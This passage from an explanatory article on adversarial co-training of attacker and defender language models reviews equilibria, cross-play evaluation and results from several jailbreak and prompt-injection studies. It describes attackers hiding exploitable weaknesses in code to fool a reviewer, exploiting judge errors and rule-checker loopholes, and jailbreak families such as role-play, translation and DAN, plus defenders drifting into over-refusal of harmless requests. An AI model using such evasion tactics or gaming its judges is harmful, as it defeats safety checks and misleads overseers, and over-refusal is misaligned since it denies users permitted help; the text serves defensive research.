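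Both equilibria follow from the assumptions about scores and the assumption that an ideal defender exists. La Malfa and colleagues also prove that if an attacker shifts a share *δ* of its prompts, any defender's average score changes by at most 2*δ*, so shifting 5% of the prompts changes it by at most 0.1. Refusing everything therefore remains close to the best choice against a slightly different attacker. To prove that it remains the best choice, they have to assume that the defender still cannot score above 0 against the new attacker.

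The result applies to the game in the theorem but not directly to the rewards that Liu and colleagues use in training. If each reward component counts for one point, as before, a defender that refuses everything averages +1, because half the seeds are harmless. A defender that refuses only the harmful requests and answers the rest averages +2. A defender that can tell the two kinds apart therefore gains by answering the harmless requests, so refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium.

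If the defender can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, refusing everything earns more reward than complying with everything, which earns an average of 0. The training reward therefore favours over-refusal when the attacker disguises its prompts well. Self-RedTeam has both the attacker and the defender reason privately before they respond, and this seems to help. An 8-billion-parameter Llama defender answered 85% of harmless requests that looked harmful when it reasoned first, but only 53% without that reasoning.

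### Two roles in one set of weights

The second objection from La Malfa and colleagues concerns self-play with a single network. Let *r* be the defender's score in one exchange and *π* the probability that the shared model assigns to a piece of text. The combined update follows the average of

*r* × [∇ log *π*(answer | prompt) − ∇ log *π*(prompt)].

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that makes the text more probable. The first term trains the defender and the second trains the attacker, with a minus sign because the attacker's reward is −*r*. When the defender resists, *r* is positive, so the update makes the safe answer more probable and the failed prompt less probable. When the attack succeeds, *r* is negative and both effects reverse.

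La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict because they act on the same weights, leaving both roles stuck at a compromise. They call this self-consistency.

The update is a fair description of the training algorithm, but the claim that it leads to stagnation is an interpretation. Any attacker learns to write failed prompts less often and successful prompts more often, even if it has its own weights. When the attacker and defender share weights, a change meant to alter the model's prompts may also alter its answers. This could help or harm the defender, depending on how the two roles' update directions align, which the paper doesn't measure. The two roles also receive different instructions, so a large network might keep them mostly separate.

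Self-RedTeam measures each role's rewards against that role's own average before updating the model. When nearly all attacks fail, a failed attack earns close to the average reward, so the update barely lowers the probability of its prompt.

The paper's formal definitions make the attacker's objective the exact negative of the defender's, with the same weights in both. If training followed these definitions literally, the two full gradients would cancel and the model would never change. The update above doesn't cancel because it keeps only the part of each gradient that runs through that role's own text. The definitions therefore don't prove stagnation either, and experiments are needed to tell whether sharing weights weakens training.

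### Separate adapters and the tournament

The proposed remedy is Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, described earlier, which gives each role its own adapter on a frozen base model. Each role can then affect the other only through the text it writes, which removes the direct interference. But the judge, the seeds and the rewards stay the same, so the theorem's other conditions are no easier to meet.

La Malfa and colleagues compared the two designs in a tournament. Each method's attacker rewrote the same 100 harmful requests for use against the other method's defender, with models of equal size. GPT-5.4, with reasoning set to high, counted an attack as successful only if the defender gave substantive harmful help.

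| Attacker | Defender | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 12% for a result of 6%, and about 11% to 26% for a result of 17%. The gap is probably not due to chance in which requests were chosen. But the attacker and the defender both change between the rows, so the adapter attackers might be stronger, the Self-RedTeam defenders might be weaker, or both.

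In a separate test, the adapter attackers also did better when both methods attacked the same untrained base model, which supports the first explanation. The evidence about the defenders is weaker. At 7 billion parameters, the adapter attacker's success rate fell from 24% against the base model to 18% against the Self-RedTeam defender, a drop of a quarter. The Self-RedTeam attacker's rate fell from 9% against the base model to 6% against the adapter defender, a drop of a third. The difference between these drops is small and comes from two different attackers, and the tournament doesn't include one attacker facing both trained defenders.

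The attackers' greater strength also doesn't show that interference was the cause. According to a GPT-5.4 review of the transcripts, the 3-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to write a usable prompt and gave advice on improving prompts instead. Some of the gap at that size therefore comes from this basic failure.

Separate adapters also introduce instability. One of the 7-billion-parameter runs, with larger adapters, collapsed between steps 50 and 100, and the model's rate of answering harmless requests fell from 90% to 3%. La Malfa and colleagues say that a collapsed model typically prints strings of exclamation marks.

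### MAGIC's sequential game

Wen and colleagues use two separate models in MAGIC. Because the defender always sees the attack before answering, they choose a stricter definition of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect equilibrium. The defender must give a best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends, and the attacker chooses the prompts that do best against this defender.

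The stricter definition rules out the equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything, as long as the reward favours helpful answers. That equilibrium is possible only because the attacker never sends a harmless request. Under the stricter definition, the defender must answer such a request well even if it never arrives. MAGIC's rewards favour helpful answers, giving 1.5 points for safely answering a harmless request and 0.5 for refusing it.

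The stricter definition also closes a gap in the earlier theorem. Liu and colleagues treat the defender's answer to a prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their answers. With sampling, the theorem's argument shows only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. A defender could give an unsafe answer to some prompt a third of the time, scoring −1, and a very helpful one otherwise, scoring +1, averaging +⅓. This can happen only on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends and that have a safe answer worth more than 0. For a plainly malicious request, the best safe score is 0, so any chance of an unsafe answer would pull the average below 0.

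Wen and colleagues prove that every answer the defender might give at a subgame-perfect equilibrium is safe. Each prompt has a safe fallback that scores at least 0, so the best available answer also scores at least 0, and a defender that always responds optimally never scores below that. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker, because the definition of the equilibrium already requires the defender to give the best answer to every prompt. It is difficult to train a model that meets this definition.

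Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute such an equilibrium for language models, so they approximate it by taking turns. The attacker first learns from a collection of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks. Training then alternates in turns of 15 steps:

1. The frozen attacker writes one attack for each seed, and the defender learns from four answers to it, which moves it towards its best response.
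2. The attacker learns from four attacks for each seed, and the frozen defender answers each one.

Each turn falls short of what the theory requires. Fifteen steps may not bring either side close to a best response. The defender practises only on prompts the current attacker writes, though the definition covers every prompt. The attacker trains against a frozen defender that hasn't yet learned to answer the new attacks, whereas in theory the defender would already have the best answer to each of them. The theorem also doesn't show that taking turns converges, and in the two-guard game it can cycle.

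Wen and colleagues conclude that the game gradually stabilises and reaches an equilibrium. They base this on attack success rates for 320 harmful requests, with attackers saved at different stages of training tested against defenders saved at different stages. The comparison includes only attackers from the same training run, so it can't show how well the best possible attacker against a given defender would do.

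MAGIC's other results suggest that the attacker was not a best response. With one attempt at each of 600 harmful requests, the trained attacker succeeded against the MAGIC defender 9% of the time, while an untrained Qwen model given the same instructions succeeded 10.5% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but training gave the attacker no measurable advantage against this defender. AutoDAN-turbo, an outside attack that searches over many attempts, succeeded on 55% of 320 harmful requests against the 7-billion-parameter defender.

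## Why can the win rate against the co-trained attacker mislead?

During co-training, developers usually watch how often the current attacker beats the current defender. Both models keep changing, so this rate alone can't show which of them caused it to rise or fall. If the attack success rate falls from 30% to 15%, the defender may have learned to resist more attacks, or the attacker may have become worse at writing them. MAGIC's attacker, which did no better than an untrained model, shows that the second can happen.

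A flat win rate is also hard to interpret. It can mean that both sides are improving together or cycling, as in the Red Queen examples, or that both have stopped learning. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peer Pressure* that the defender's reward also keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so we can't tell from a rising reward alone whether it reflects progress or a stalled opponent.

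### Two training runs with the same win rate

Developers can tell these cases apart with a cross-play matrix. They save checkpoints of both models during training, then test every saved attacker against every saved defender. The two matrices below use made-up attack success rates. Defenders D1 to D3 and attackers A1 to A3 are numbered from earliest to latest.

In the progress run, both sides improve:

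| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| D2 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| D3 | 5% | 15% | 30% |

In the cycling run, each side keeps answering the other's last move:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| D2 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| D3 | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the win rate during training, when each attacker faces the defender from the same stage. This rate is 30% throughout both runs.

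The cells next to the diagonal don't distinguish the runs either. In both, each new attacker does well against the previous defender (50% or 60%), and each new defender holds the previous attacker to a low win rate (15% or 10%). A developer who tested each checkpoint only against the previous opponent would think both runs were going well.

The two runs differ in the corners. At the bottom left, the first attacker succeeds against the latest defender 5% of the time in the progress run and 60% in the cycling run. At the top right, the latest attacker succeeds against the first defender 70% of the time in the progress run and 10% in the cycling run. The row averages fall from 50% to 32% to 17% as the defender improves, but stay at 33% when it cycles.

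A fall in the win rate can come from a better defender or a worse attacker. In the progress run, A2's win rate against D2 is 30%. The rate drops to 15% when the better defender D3 replaces D2, and also when the worse attacker A1 replaces A2.

If both sides had stalled completely, every cell would be 30%. A cycle can produce the same table if the checkpoints are too far apart. For example, if the cycling run repeats every three checkpoints and the developers save only one in three, every saved checkpoint would contain the same pair of strategies.

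Neither matrix measures over-refusal. A defender that refused more requests of every kind over time could produce the first matrix, so developers still need to test the defender on harmless requests.

### Testing against earlier opponents

Researchers in competitive co-evolution faced this problem long before anyone trained language models this way. In *Tracking the Red Queen*, Cliff and Miller (1995) proposed plots of the "current individual versus ancestral opponents". After a run, they tested the best individual from each generation against the best opponents from earlier generations, then drew the table of results as an image with one pixel for each pairing. A defender's tests fill the cells below the diagonal, and an attacker's tests fill the cells above it.

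A version that takes less compute keeps only the initial opponent. Tava, for example, scored each attacker checkpoint against the original defender, so that changes in the defender couldn't affect the result. Testing each defender against A1 gives 30%, 15% and 5% in the progress run, and 30%, 10% and 60% in the cycling run. But if training stopped at the second checkpoint, the cycling run would look slightly better than the progress run.

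The initial opponent is also usually weak. Each side can learn to beat its initial opponent and then cycle among strategies that all beat it, so this test would show the early improvement but not the cycling. Once an attacker beats the initial defender every time, its score can't rise any further, even if it is still learning.

Adding opponents from throughout the run to the evaluation can reveal forgetting and the return of earlier strategies, but these opponents use only strategies that the run has already discovered.

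### A code-security game

Pahwa and colleagues at AWS applied most of these tests to a single system, first in code security and then in jailbreaking. In the code game, the attacker edits a real web application, a bookmark manager called Grimoire. The attacker receives a development task, a known type of weakness, and a place in the code where researchers have confirmed an exploit can work. On 70% of tasks, it must complete the task while hiding that weakness in the code, and on the rest it must make a harmless edit. The defender reviews the edit and reports whether it sees a weakness and how confident it is.

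A program then applies the edit, builds the application, runs its tests and tries the exploit. The attacker gets no reward if the edit breaks the application or if a supposed hidden weakness can't be exploited. Otherwise, its reward is higher when the defenders have less confidence in the correct answer. Each side consists of four adapters on the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model. The two sides take turns training, with the other side frozen.

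Over 1,000 rounds, the attacker's evasion rate against the current defenders stayed near 0.14, and a line fitted to the results fell by only 0.005. But its evasion rate against the initial defender rose from 0.19 to 0.37. The defender's balanced accuracy against the initial attacker also rose, from 62% to 89%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable edits the defender catches and the share of harmless edits it clears, so guessing gives 50%. These gains are hard to explain if both sides had stalled.

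The evasion rate counts every attempt, including edits that break the application, so an attacker could raise it just by breaking the application less often. About 70% of edits worked when the game began, so making all of them work would raise the rate from 0.19 to only about 0.27. To reach 0.37, the attacker must also have become better at hiding weaknesses.

Pahwa and colleagues also give the same two figures, 0.19 and 0.37, for an experiment in which the defender stayed frozen while the attacker trained. They don't explain whether two measurements happened to agree or they described one measurement in two ways. If there was only one measurement, it may reflect what an attacker can learn from a fixed defender rather than what it learned during co-training.

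The cross-play matrix is better evidence, partly because it includes only edits that passed the program's checks. Its layout is the same as in the made-up examples, with 120 edits in each cell:

| Pairing | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Later defenders against earlier attackers (lower left) | 0.05 |
| Attacker and defender from the same time (diagonal) | 0.14 |
| Earlier defenders against later attackers (upper right) | 0.38 |

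This looks like the progress run. The best and worst defender checkpoints differ by 31 percentage points when averaged over all attackers, and the best and worst attacker checkpoints differ by 33 points when averaged over all defenders.

Pahwa and colleagues also tested how much of the matrix could be explained by general skill. They predicted each cell from its row and column averages. In the made-up progress run, this method predicts every cell to within 5 points. In the cycling run, every average is the same, so it predicts 33% everywhere and is wrong by as much as 27 points.

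In the real matrix, the variation left over after accounting for the averages was six times what sampling noise would produce. This suggests that some defenders were unusually good or bad against particular attackers, on top of the general improvement. But the researchers treat this as a description rather than a formal test, because success rates can't fall below zero, and that limit can create leftover variation by itself. The made-up progress run has the same problem in its bottom-left cell, where the averages predict 0.6% but the actual rate is 5%.

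### When noise looks like a cycle

Another possible test is to count "incomparable" pairs of defenders, meaning pairs in which each defender does better than the other against at least one attacker. The progress run has no such pairs, while all three pairs in the cycling run are incomparable.

With real measurements, this count of crossing pairs can be useless. Pahwa and colleagues found that their count was no different from the count after randomly shuffling their results, about 14 of 15 pairs. They warn that noise makes almost any two rows cross somewhere, so the count can't distinguish steady improvement from a cycle.

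Suppose a later defender lets through 11% of attacks from each of six attackers, while an earlier one lets through 14%. If each defender faces 120 attempts per attacker, there is about an 80% chance that the later one will look worse against at least one attacker, even though it is better against all six.

This explanation works best for checkpoints that are close together. Noise would seldom hide a difference of 30 points, so if defenders from opposite ends of training also cross, some of them may really have specialised.

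The win rate can also swing without any cycle. In a separate 36-round experiment, Pahwa and colleagues froze the models' weights and let both sides adapt only through written lists of tactics. Over successive six-round periods, the attacker's evasion rate was 50%, 25%, 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%. Each period contained only two to four vulnerable edits, too few to show that the two sides were overtaking each other. When the researchers grouped the rounds into three longer blocks and simulated an attacker that never changed, 28% of the simulations varied at least as much as the real results, so they concluded that the curve was not evidence of adaptation.

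### Freezing one side in a jailbreak game

In the jailbreak version of the system, a guard model decides whether a prompt may reach the chat model, a frozen Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to try to get it past the guard and obtain a harmful answer from the chat model. The guards and attackers are adapters on a smaller Qwen model.

The attacker's success rate again stayed flat against the current guard, averaging 11%, while rising from 14% to 41% against the initial guard. Pahwa and colleagues then tested the final attacker against several others:

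| Guard facing the final attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Co-trained guard after 25% of training | 38.2% |
| Co-trained guard after 50% of training | 31.5% |
| Guard trained against a frozen attacker | 18.6% |
| Final co-trained guard | 9.3% |

The co-trained guards' results correspond to the last column of a cross-play matrix. They fall steadily, unlike the 10%, 60% and 30% in the cycling run. The final guard also held earlier attackers below 9.3%, while refusing only slightly more safe prompts. With it in place, the system refused 3.8% of a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 3.5% before co-training.

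Some of the fall probably happened because the final guard had trained against recent versions of the final attacker, while earlier guards had not.

The same bias affects the comparison with the guard that trained against a frozen attacker. The test attacker came from the co-training run, so only the co-trained guard had practised against earlier versions of it. This makes the other guard's rate of 18.6%, twice the co-trained guard's, weaker evidence that training against an adapting opponent helped.

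The code game allows a more neutral comparison because the defenders were tested on a standard set of edits to four applications they had never trained on. Balanced accuracy was 59.3% before reinforcement learning, 60.8% after training against a frozen attacker and 64.8% after co-training. The adapting attacker was associated with 4.0 of the 5.5 points gained.

Even this experiment doesn't prove that an attacker has to adapt. The frozen attackers had received only supervised training, so a stronger frozen attacker, or a large collection of varied attacks, might have worked better. If the win rate has been flat for a long time, developers can investigate why by freezing the defender and continuing to train the attacker. If the attacker starts winning more often, it was still able to learn, and the defender had been keeping up with it. If the win rate stays flat, the attacker may be stuck,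 or it may just need more training.

### Outside opponents and fresh attackers

Testing against an outside opponent helps show whether a model has gained general skill or only become familiar with its training partner. Pahwa and colleagues tested their jailbreak attacker against WildGuard, a published guard that was not part of the co-training. The attacker's success rate rose from 12.4% at the start of co-training to 27.8% at the end, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of the opponents it trained against.

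However, WildGuard is not completely independent of those opponents. They are the same size as WildGuard and were trained on the same examples before co-training began, so attacks that work on one may transfer to the other more easily than to an unrelated guard.

Pahwa and colleagues also compare the 27.8% with the 8.9% success rate of a published test set against WildGuard, a ratio of 3.1, but about half of that test set's prompts are harmless and can't produce a successful attack. Counting only the harmful prompts raises the test set's success rate to about 18% and lowers the ratio to about 1.6. The two rates also come from different judges. Harmless prompts don't affect the rise from 12.4% to 27.8%, because both measurements use the same set of harmful goals.

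Outside tests of a defender need the same care. In the code game, the defender reached 62.3% balanced accuracy on vulnerable edits written by an attacker from a separate training run. It had scored 59.3% before reinforcement learning, but on different edits, so Pahwa and colleagues don't treat the difference as an improvement.

Established attack methods offer another way to test a defender. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested a co-trained defender on five families of attack that it hadn't trained against. Its score combined whether the model refused with how specific and convincing the answer was. The average score fell by 43%, but results varied widely by attack. On one benchmark, the score for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by repeated mutation, fell by 75%, while the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The translation score was still low, but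 a test against the co-trained attacker alone could have missed the increase.

Fixed attacks also don't adapt to the finished defender. To test the defender against attacks that do, developers need to freeze it and train a new attacker against it. In the progress run, D3 holds A1 to a 5% success rate and A2 to 15%, so it is clearly better than its predecessors. But each new attacker in that run succeeded 50% of the time against the previous defender, and the matrix doesn't include an A4. If the pattern continued, A4 would also succeed against D3 half the time, so despite its lasting progress against known attackers, D3 would be as vulnerable to the next one as earlier defenders were.

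Testing only the final defender with a fresh attacker would show how vulnerable it is, but not whether it had improved. To measure improvement, developers would have to train a fresh attacker against each defender checkpoint, using the same amount of training each time. A falling success rate would mean that weaknesses were becoming harder for this kind of attacker to find. A low rate could still mean that the fresh attackers were poor, because each is only an approximate best response and can miss a weakness.

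### The number of attempts

The attack budget can hide progress or make it easier to see. Tava tested three attackers against the original defender on 26 harmful goals. By the end of training, they succeeded on the first attempt for 73%, 58% and 81% of the goals. With eight attempts per goal, all three reached 100%, so the eight-attempt score couldn't show the differences between them or any further improvement.

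The same thing would happen in the progress run. Suppose the attacker gets eight independent attempts, each with the success rate in the table. Against D1, the three attackers' rates rise from 30%, 50% and 70% to 94%, 99.6% and almost 100%, which hides most of the attackers' improvement. Against D3, they rise from 5%, 15% and 30% to 34%, 73% and 94%, which makes the differences larger. An attempt budget that works well for comparing attackers against a strong defender can therefore hide the differences between them against a weak one.

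When attacks rarely work, single-attempt success rates can be too low to compare reliably. Rates of 1% and 2% are hard to distinguish with a few hundred attempts, but allowing more attempts per goal widens the gap. Developers therefore need to test several limits on attempts per goal and use the same limits for every checkpoint.

### Using one judge for training and testing

Judging errors can also make the attacker appear to improve. Suppose an attacker really succeeds 10% of the time and the judge counts 5% of its failures as successes, giving a measured rate of 14.5%. Training rewards the attacker for these errors as well as for real successes. If the attacker learns to cause more errors, and the judge miscounts 20% of its failures, the measured rate rises to 28% even though the attacker is no better at obtaining harmful answers.

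Defenders can also benefit from a judge's mistakes, since training doesn't penalise harmful answers that the judge misses. Using the same judge for the final test would miss those kinds of answers again.

Tava used the same HarmBench classifier to reward and evaluate the attacker, and acknowledges that the classifier's preferences may have influenced which strategies the attacker learned. Markasserithodi and colleagues used StrongREJECT scoring both to train their attacker and for their main evaluation, but also ran some tests with a different benchmark's judge.

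In code security, researchers can check a judge's verdicts by running real exploits. Pahwa and colleagues did this on 600 edits to test a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code. The program flagged 35 of the 191 edits that no exploit could trigger, and missed 19 of the 409 that an exploit did trigger. An attacker rewarded for fooling this program could have earned points for weaknesses that didn't exist, so the researchers used the exploits to decide the reward.

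Jailbreaks have no equivalent test, so Pahwa and colleagues used different classifiers for training and evaluation, following HarmBench, which provides one for training and another for reporting results. They also evaluated their final guard on a separate set of prompts with two judges, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. The measured attack success rate was 4.6% with WildGuard and 5.3% with Llama Guard 3, compared with 36.0% and 37.1% without a guard. The two judges' verdicts matched in 91% of the cases without a guard, but less often in the tests with few successful attacks.

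Llama Guard is the more independent check, because WildGuard was also one of the guards in the comparison and the co-trained guard had learned from WildGuard's training examples. The attacker-side results, including the rise from 12.4% to 27.8%, rely on HarmBench's reporting classifier. This is a different model from the classifier used in training, but both come from HarmBench, so they may share some mistakes.

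## Do real training runs settle, oscillate or stall?

Published training runs have settled, oscillated and stalled. In one, the attack success rate dips and recovers repeatedly. In others, it falls and levels off, or the attacker keeps using one kind of attack and stops finding anything new. Most of these runs are short, so their curves often fit more than one explanation.

### Dips and recoveries

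The clearest oscillation comes from OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker the company described in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues gave it a tool that tests draft attacks on the defender and returns the defender's response, sometimes with the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. The attacker can revise its draft before submitting a final version, and only the final version counts towards the reward.

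The researchers ran smaller experiments on direct prompt injection to study how training unfolds. A program checked whether the attacker had got the defender to break a developer's rule. The attacker started as an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without refusing, and the defender started as one of the smaller GPT-5 models.

The attacker's success rate fell and recovered several times. According to Wallace and colleagues, it fell each time the defender learned to stop a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The two-guard game would produce the same curve, with the attacker returning to old strategies instead of finding new ones. However, the strategies in this run appeared in a rough order of difficulty, from simple attempts to override the developer's message to attacks that imitate the defender's private reasoning.

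The researchers also tested attackers and defenders from different stages against each other. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones, whichever defender checkpoint they faced. In the made-up cycling run, the last attacker did worse than the first one against the first defender, so a cycle of that kind would have shown up in this test.

This comparison ranks the attackers, so it doesn't rule out the defender losing old protections as its opponents improve. The evidence about the defender is that it resisted held-out prompt injections more and more reliably as training went on. Defenders trained against the learning attacker also improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against frozen attackers, even when the frozen attacker could use the testing tool.

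Some of the attackers' progress may have come from loopholes in the checking programs. In one task, the developer's rule bans Unicode symbols, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, which the program counts as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such edge cases. A loophole like this can work against both old and new defenders, so an attacker that finds one will look better against every checkpoint. None of these measurements involve jailbreaks, where a judge model gives an attacker even more room for such tricks.

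The jailbreak attacker that Pahwa and colleagues trained also kept improving, but its success rate against the current guard stayed roughly flat. Averaging may explain part of the difference. If a defender learns to stop different attacks at different times, the resulting dips in the attacker's success rate can cancel out in an average over many goals.

### Falling curves over a few rounds

Other runs show a steady decline instead. *CoDeL* (2026), a study of indirect prompt injection, reports ten rounds of co-training and two experiments in which only one side learned:

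| Which side learned | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

When only the defender learned, most of the fall came in the first three rounds, which took the rate to 4.5%. The rate fell more slowly and less steadily when the attacker also learned. *CoDeL* attributes the slower decline to continued pressure from new attacks, and argues that this pressure makes the defender generalise.

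The first part of that explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in more than whether the attacker could learn. The defender that trained alone faced a fixed public test suite called AgentDojo, not a frozen copy of the co-trained attacker. The attacker that trained alone started with a success rate of 27.3%, so it evidently faced an early, weak defender. Its improvement doesn't show that the attacker could still learn against the last-round defender, so the final rate of 3.2% may partly reflect a stalled attacker.

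CHASE, the jailbreak system that Markasserithodi and colleagues published in June 2026, ran for three rounds. Its attacker is a 14-billion-parameter Hermes model that starts without any example jailbreaks. It earns a reward only if it gets a detailed answer that is faithful to the original harmful request. The defender, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trains on the attacks that worked, and the next round begins with both updated models.

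The table uses the harm score and the five outside attack families described earlier. A refusal scores 0, and the maximum is 1.

| Round | Harm score, outside attacks | CHASE attacker's success rate | Harm score, CHASE attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.272 | 51% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 76% | 0.22 |

The attacker's success rate rose by half even though its harm score fell by half, because the success rate counts every answer that isn't a refusal, however harmless. Dividing the harm score by the success rate gives the average harm score of those answers, which fell from about 0.92 to 0.39 and then 0.29. Someone who tracked only the success rate would conclude that the attacker was winning.

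Markasserithodi and colleagues explain that, as the defender hardened, the attacker could no longer get past it while preserving the original request. If many "successful" attacks now produce weak or harmless answers, training the defender to refuse those prompts could increase over-refusal.

They also call the shrinking improvements "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game", but any score that keeps falling towards zero must eventually fall by smaller amounts. If each round removed 40% of the remaining harm, the scores would be 0.29, 0.17 and 0.10, which is close to the measured 0.27, 0.16 and 0.12. The three measurements fit both a defender whose score is heading for zero and one whose score levels off near 0.1.

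Three rounds are also too few to rule out a slow cycle. A cycle between two attack families, like the one in the two-guard game, repeats after two rounds. If the attacker had ten families, it might not return to the first for ten rounds. The score also comes from outside attacks, so it would not show whether the CHASE attacker and defender had settled against each other. To test that, the researchers would need a cross-play matrix.

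The average also hides differences between attacks. PAIR, which adapts its prompts to the defender's answers, still scored about 0.25 after three rounds, down from about 0.67 before training. On the benchmark where the score for translated requests rose in the first round, that score was still more than double its original level after the third.

Over-refusal is a larger concern. After one round, the defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests but answered only 44% of 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Liu and colleagues measured 92% on the same test for the original Llama model. Markasserithodi and colleagues give the defender's figures for the first round only, so some of the later fall in harm may have come from the defender refusing even more.

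An earlier system, described in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), stopped after two rounds. GPT-4o extracted attack strategies from ten research papers, and the attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, started from these. It analyzed its failures, proposed new strategies and trained on the ones that worked. The defender, a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks, then learned to refuse the successful attacks.

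They tested the attackers on 100 new goals, counting a goal as achieved if any of eight attempts worked. The results fill part of a cross-play matrix, with one column for LLM-LAT, the heavily refusing defender mentioned earlier, which took no part in the training:

| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | LLM-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 55% | – | – | 39% |
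| After round 1 | 73% | 4% | – | 57% |
| After round 2 | – | 9% | 7% | 60% |

The fall from 73% to 4% is far too large to be chance, and both tests used the same attacker, so a weaker attacker can't explain it. Later changes are small. The second attacker achieved nine of 100 goals against the first-round defender and seven against the second-round defender, a difference that could easily be noise.

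The mix of successful attacks did change. Fictional scenarios and role-play made up about a quarter of successes against the original defender, more than any other category, but less than 5% against the first-round defender. Technical abstraction and indirect questions took their place. This could be the first half of a cycle, or fictional scenarios and role-play may have permanently stopped working. Filling in the empty cells in the table would help to show which, especially the cell for the initial attacker against the final defender.

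One outside test also suggests that the second round improved the defender more than the fall from 9% to 7% against its training partner indicates. An established attack that adapts its prompt to the target succeeded 96% of the time against the first-round defender and 38% of the time against the second-round defender, according to the attack's own rule-based check.

### A plateau at the end of training

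AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in June 2026, shows both oscillation and a plateau. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1, so that its attacks are already effective when co-training begins. It then takes turns training with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender, ten steps at a time. Another copy of GPT-4.1 judges the results.

In experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacker won easily at first. As the defender learned, both sides' rewards rose and fell, and the researchers report that they converged after around 500 steps. Helpfulness on harmless requests stayed high throughout. But co-training lasted at most 500 steps, so little or no training followed to show whether the rewards would have stayed stable.

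Bullwinkel and colleagues used the defender from the start of the plateau as their final version, reasoning that neither side improved after this point and that further training risked overfitting the defender to the attacker's narrow set of strategies. By this account, the plateau looks more like a stalled attacker than an equilibrium.

Better attacks did exist. The researchers tested the defenders on DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online:

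| Defender | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 18.8% | 23.7% | 39.3% |
| Co-trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 2.0% | 25.7% |
| Co-trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% |

The defender trained against the larger attacker cut attack success by three-quarters on HarmBench and by more than nine-tenths on WildGuardTest, but by only about two-fifths on DAN. A model of this size can do better on DAN, since attacks succeeded only 10.3% of the time against the AdvGame defender that Paulus and colleagues trained from the same base model.

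Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may explain the weakness on DAN. Their comparison can't confirm this because AdvGame and AdvGRPO differ in their rewards and learning algorithms as well as their attacks.

Markasserithodi and colleagues isolated the effect of the attack source in CHASE by training a second defender with the same procedure, but on prompts collected from PAIR instead of the CHASE attacker's. This defender's harm score fell by 72% to 87% against PAIR, depending on the test set, but hardly changed against PAP, a family of attacks based on persuasion. Across all five families, the average score fell by 29%, compared with 43% for the defender trained on CHASE's own attacks. Training on a narrow range of attacks can therefore leave a defender vulnerable to other kinds.

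A run can also stall at the beginning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that without the attacker's head start, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Over three runs of 300 steps each, removing the head start raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak, another set of adversarial prompts, from 22% to 32%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the runs without the head start had a standard deviation of 17 points.

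They also shortened the turns from ten steps to one. Paulus and colleagues had found this family of algorithms unstable for co-training, but here training stayed stable with both turn lengths. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 22% with ten-step turns and 23% with one-step turns. On DAN it was 23% and 28%, a larger gap but still within the variation between runs. The swings that long turns cause in the two-guard game did not appear at this scale, at least not within 300 steps.

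### Why attackers repeat themselves

Group-relative training compares each attack with others written for the same goal. Suppose half of an attacker's attempts use a fictional framing, which succeeds 60% of the time, and half use translation, which succeeds 40% of the time. The average is 50%, so fiction scores above average and translation below it. Since there is no extra reward for having a second method, the update makes fiction more common and translation rarer, even though translation often works. Once fiction makes up 90% of attempts, the average is 58% and translation is even further below it.

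Co-training ought to correct this. Once the defender learns to refuse fictional framings, they succeed less often than translation, so the attacker would earn more reward by switching. But it earns rewards only for attacks it writes. If it now uses translation once in 10,000 attempts and each update draws on 1,500 attempts, about six in seven updates will include no translated attacks. The attacker can then stall even though a method it once used would work.

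Uniform results are another problem because, as explained earlier, the attacker learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, about 56% of groups of sixteen will contain at least one success. At 0.5%, only about 8% will. The attacker therefore learns more slowly against a strong defender, which is when it most needs to find new attacks.

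The defender can run into the same problem. In CHASE, the defender nearly always refused plain harmful requests and nearly always complied with the attacker's successful rewrites, so the answers in most groups received nearly the same reward. Reinforcement learning still raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. To raise it further, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many answers with more randomness, kept the best refusals and trained the defender to imitate them. When it produced no refusals, they had another model write some.

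### Attempts to keep attacks varied

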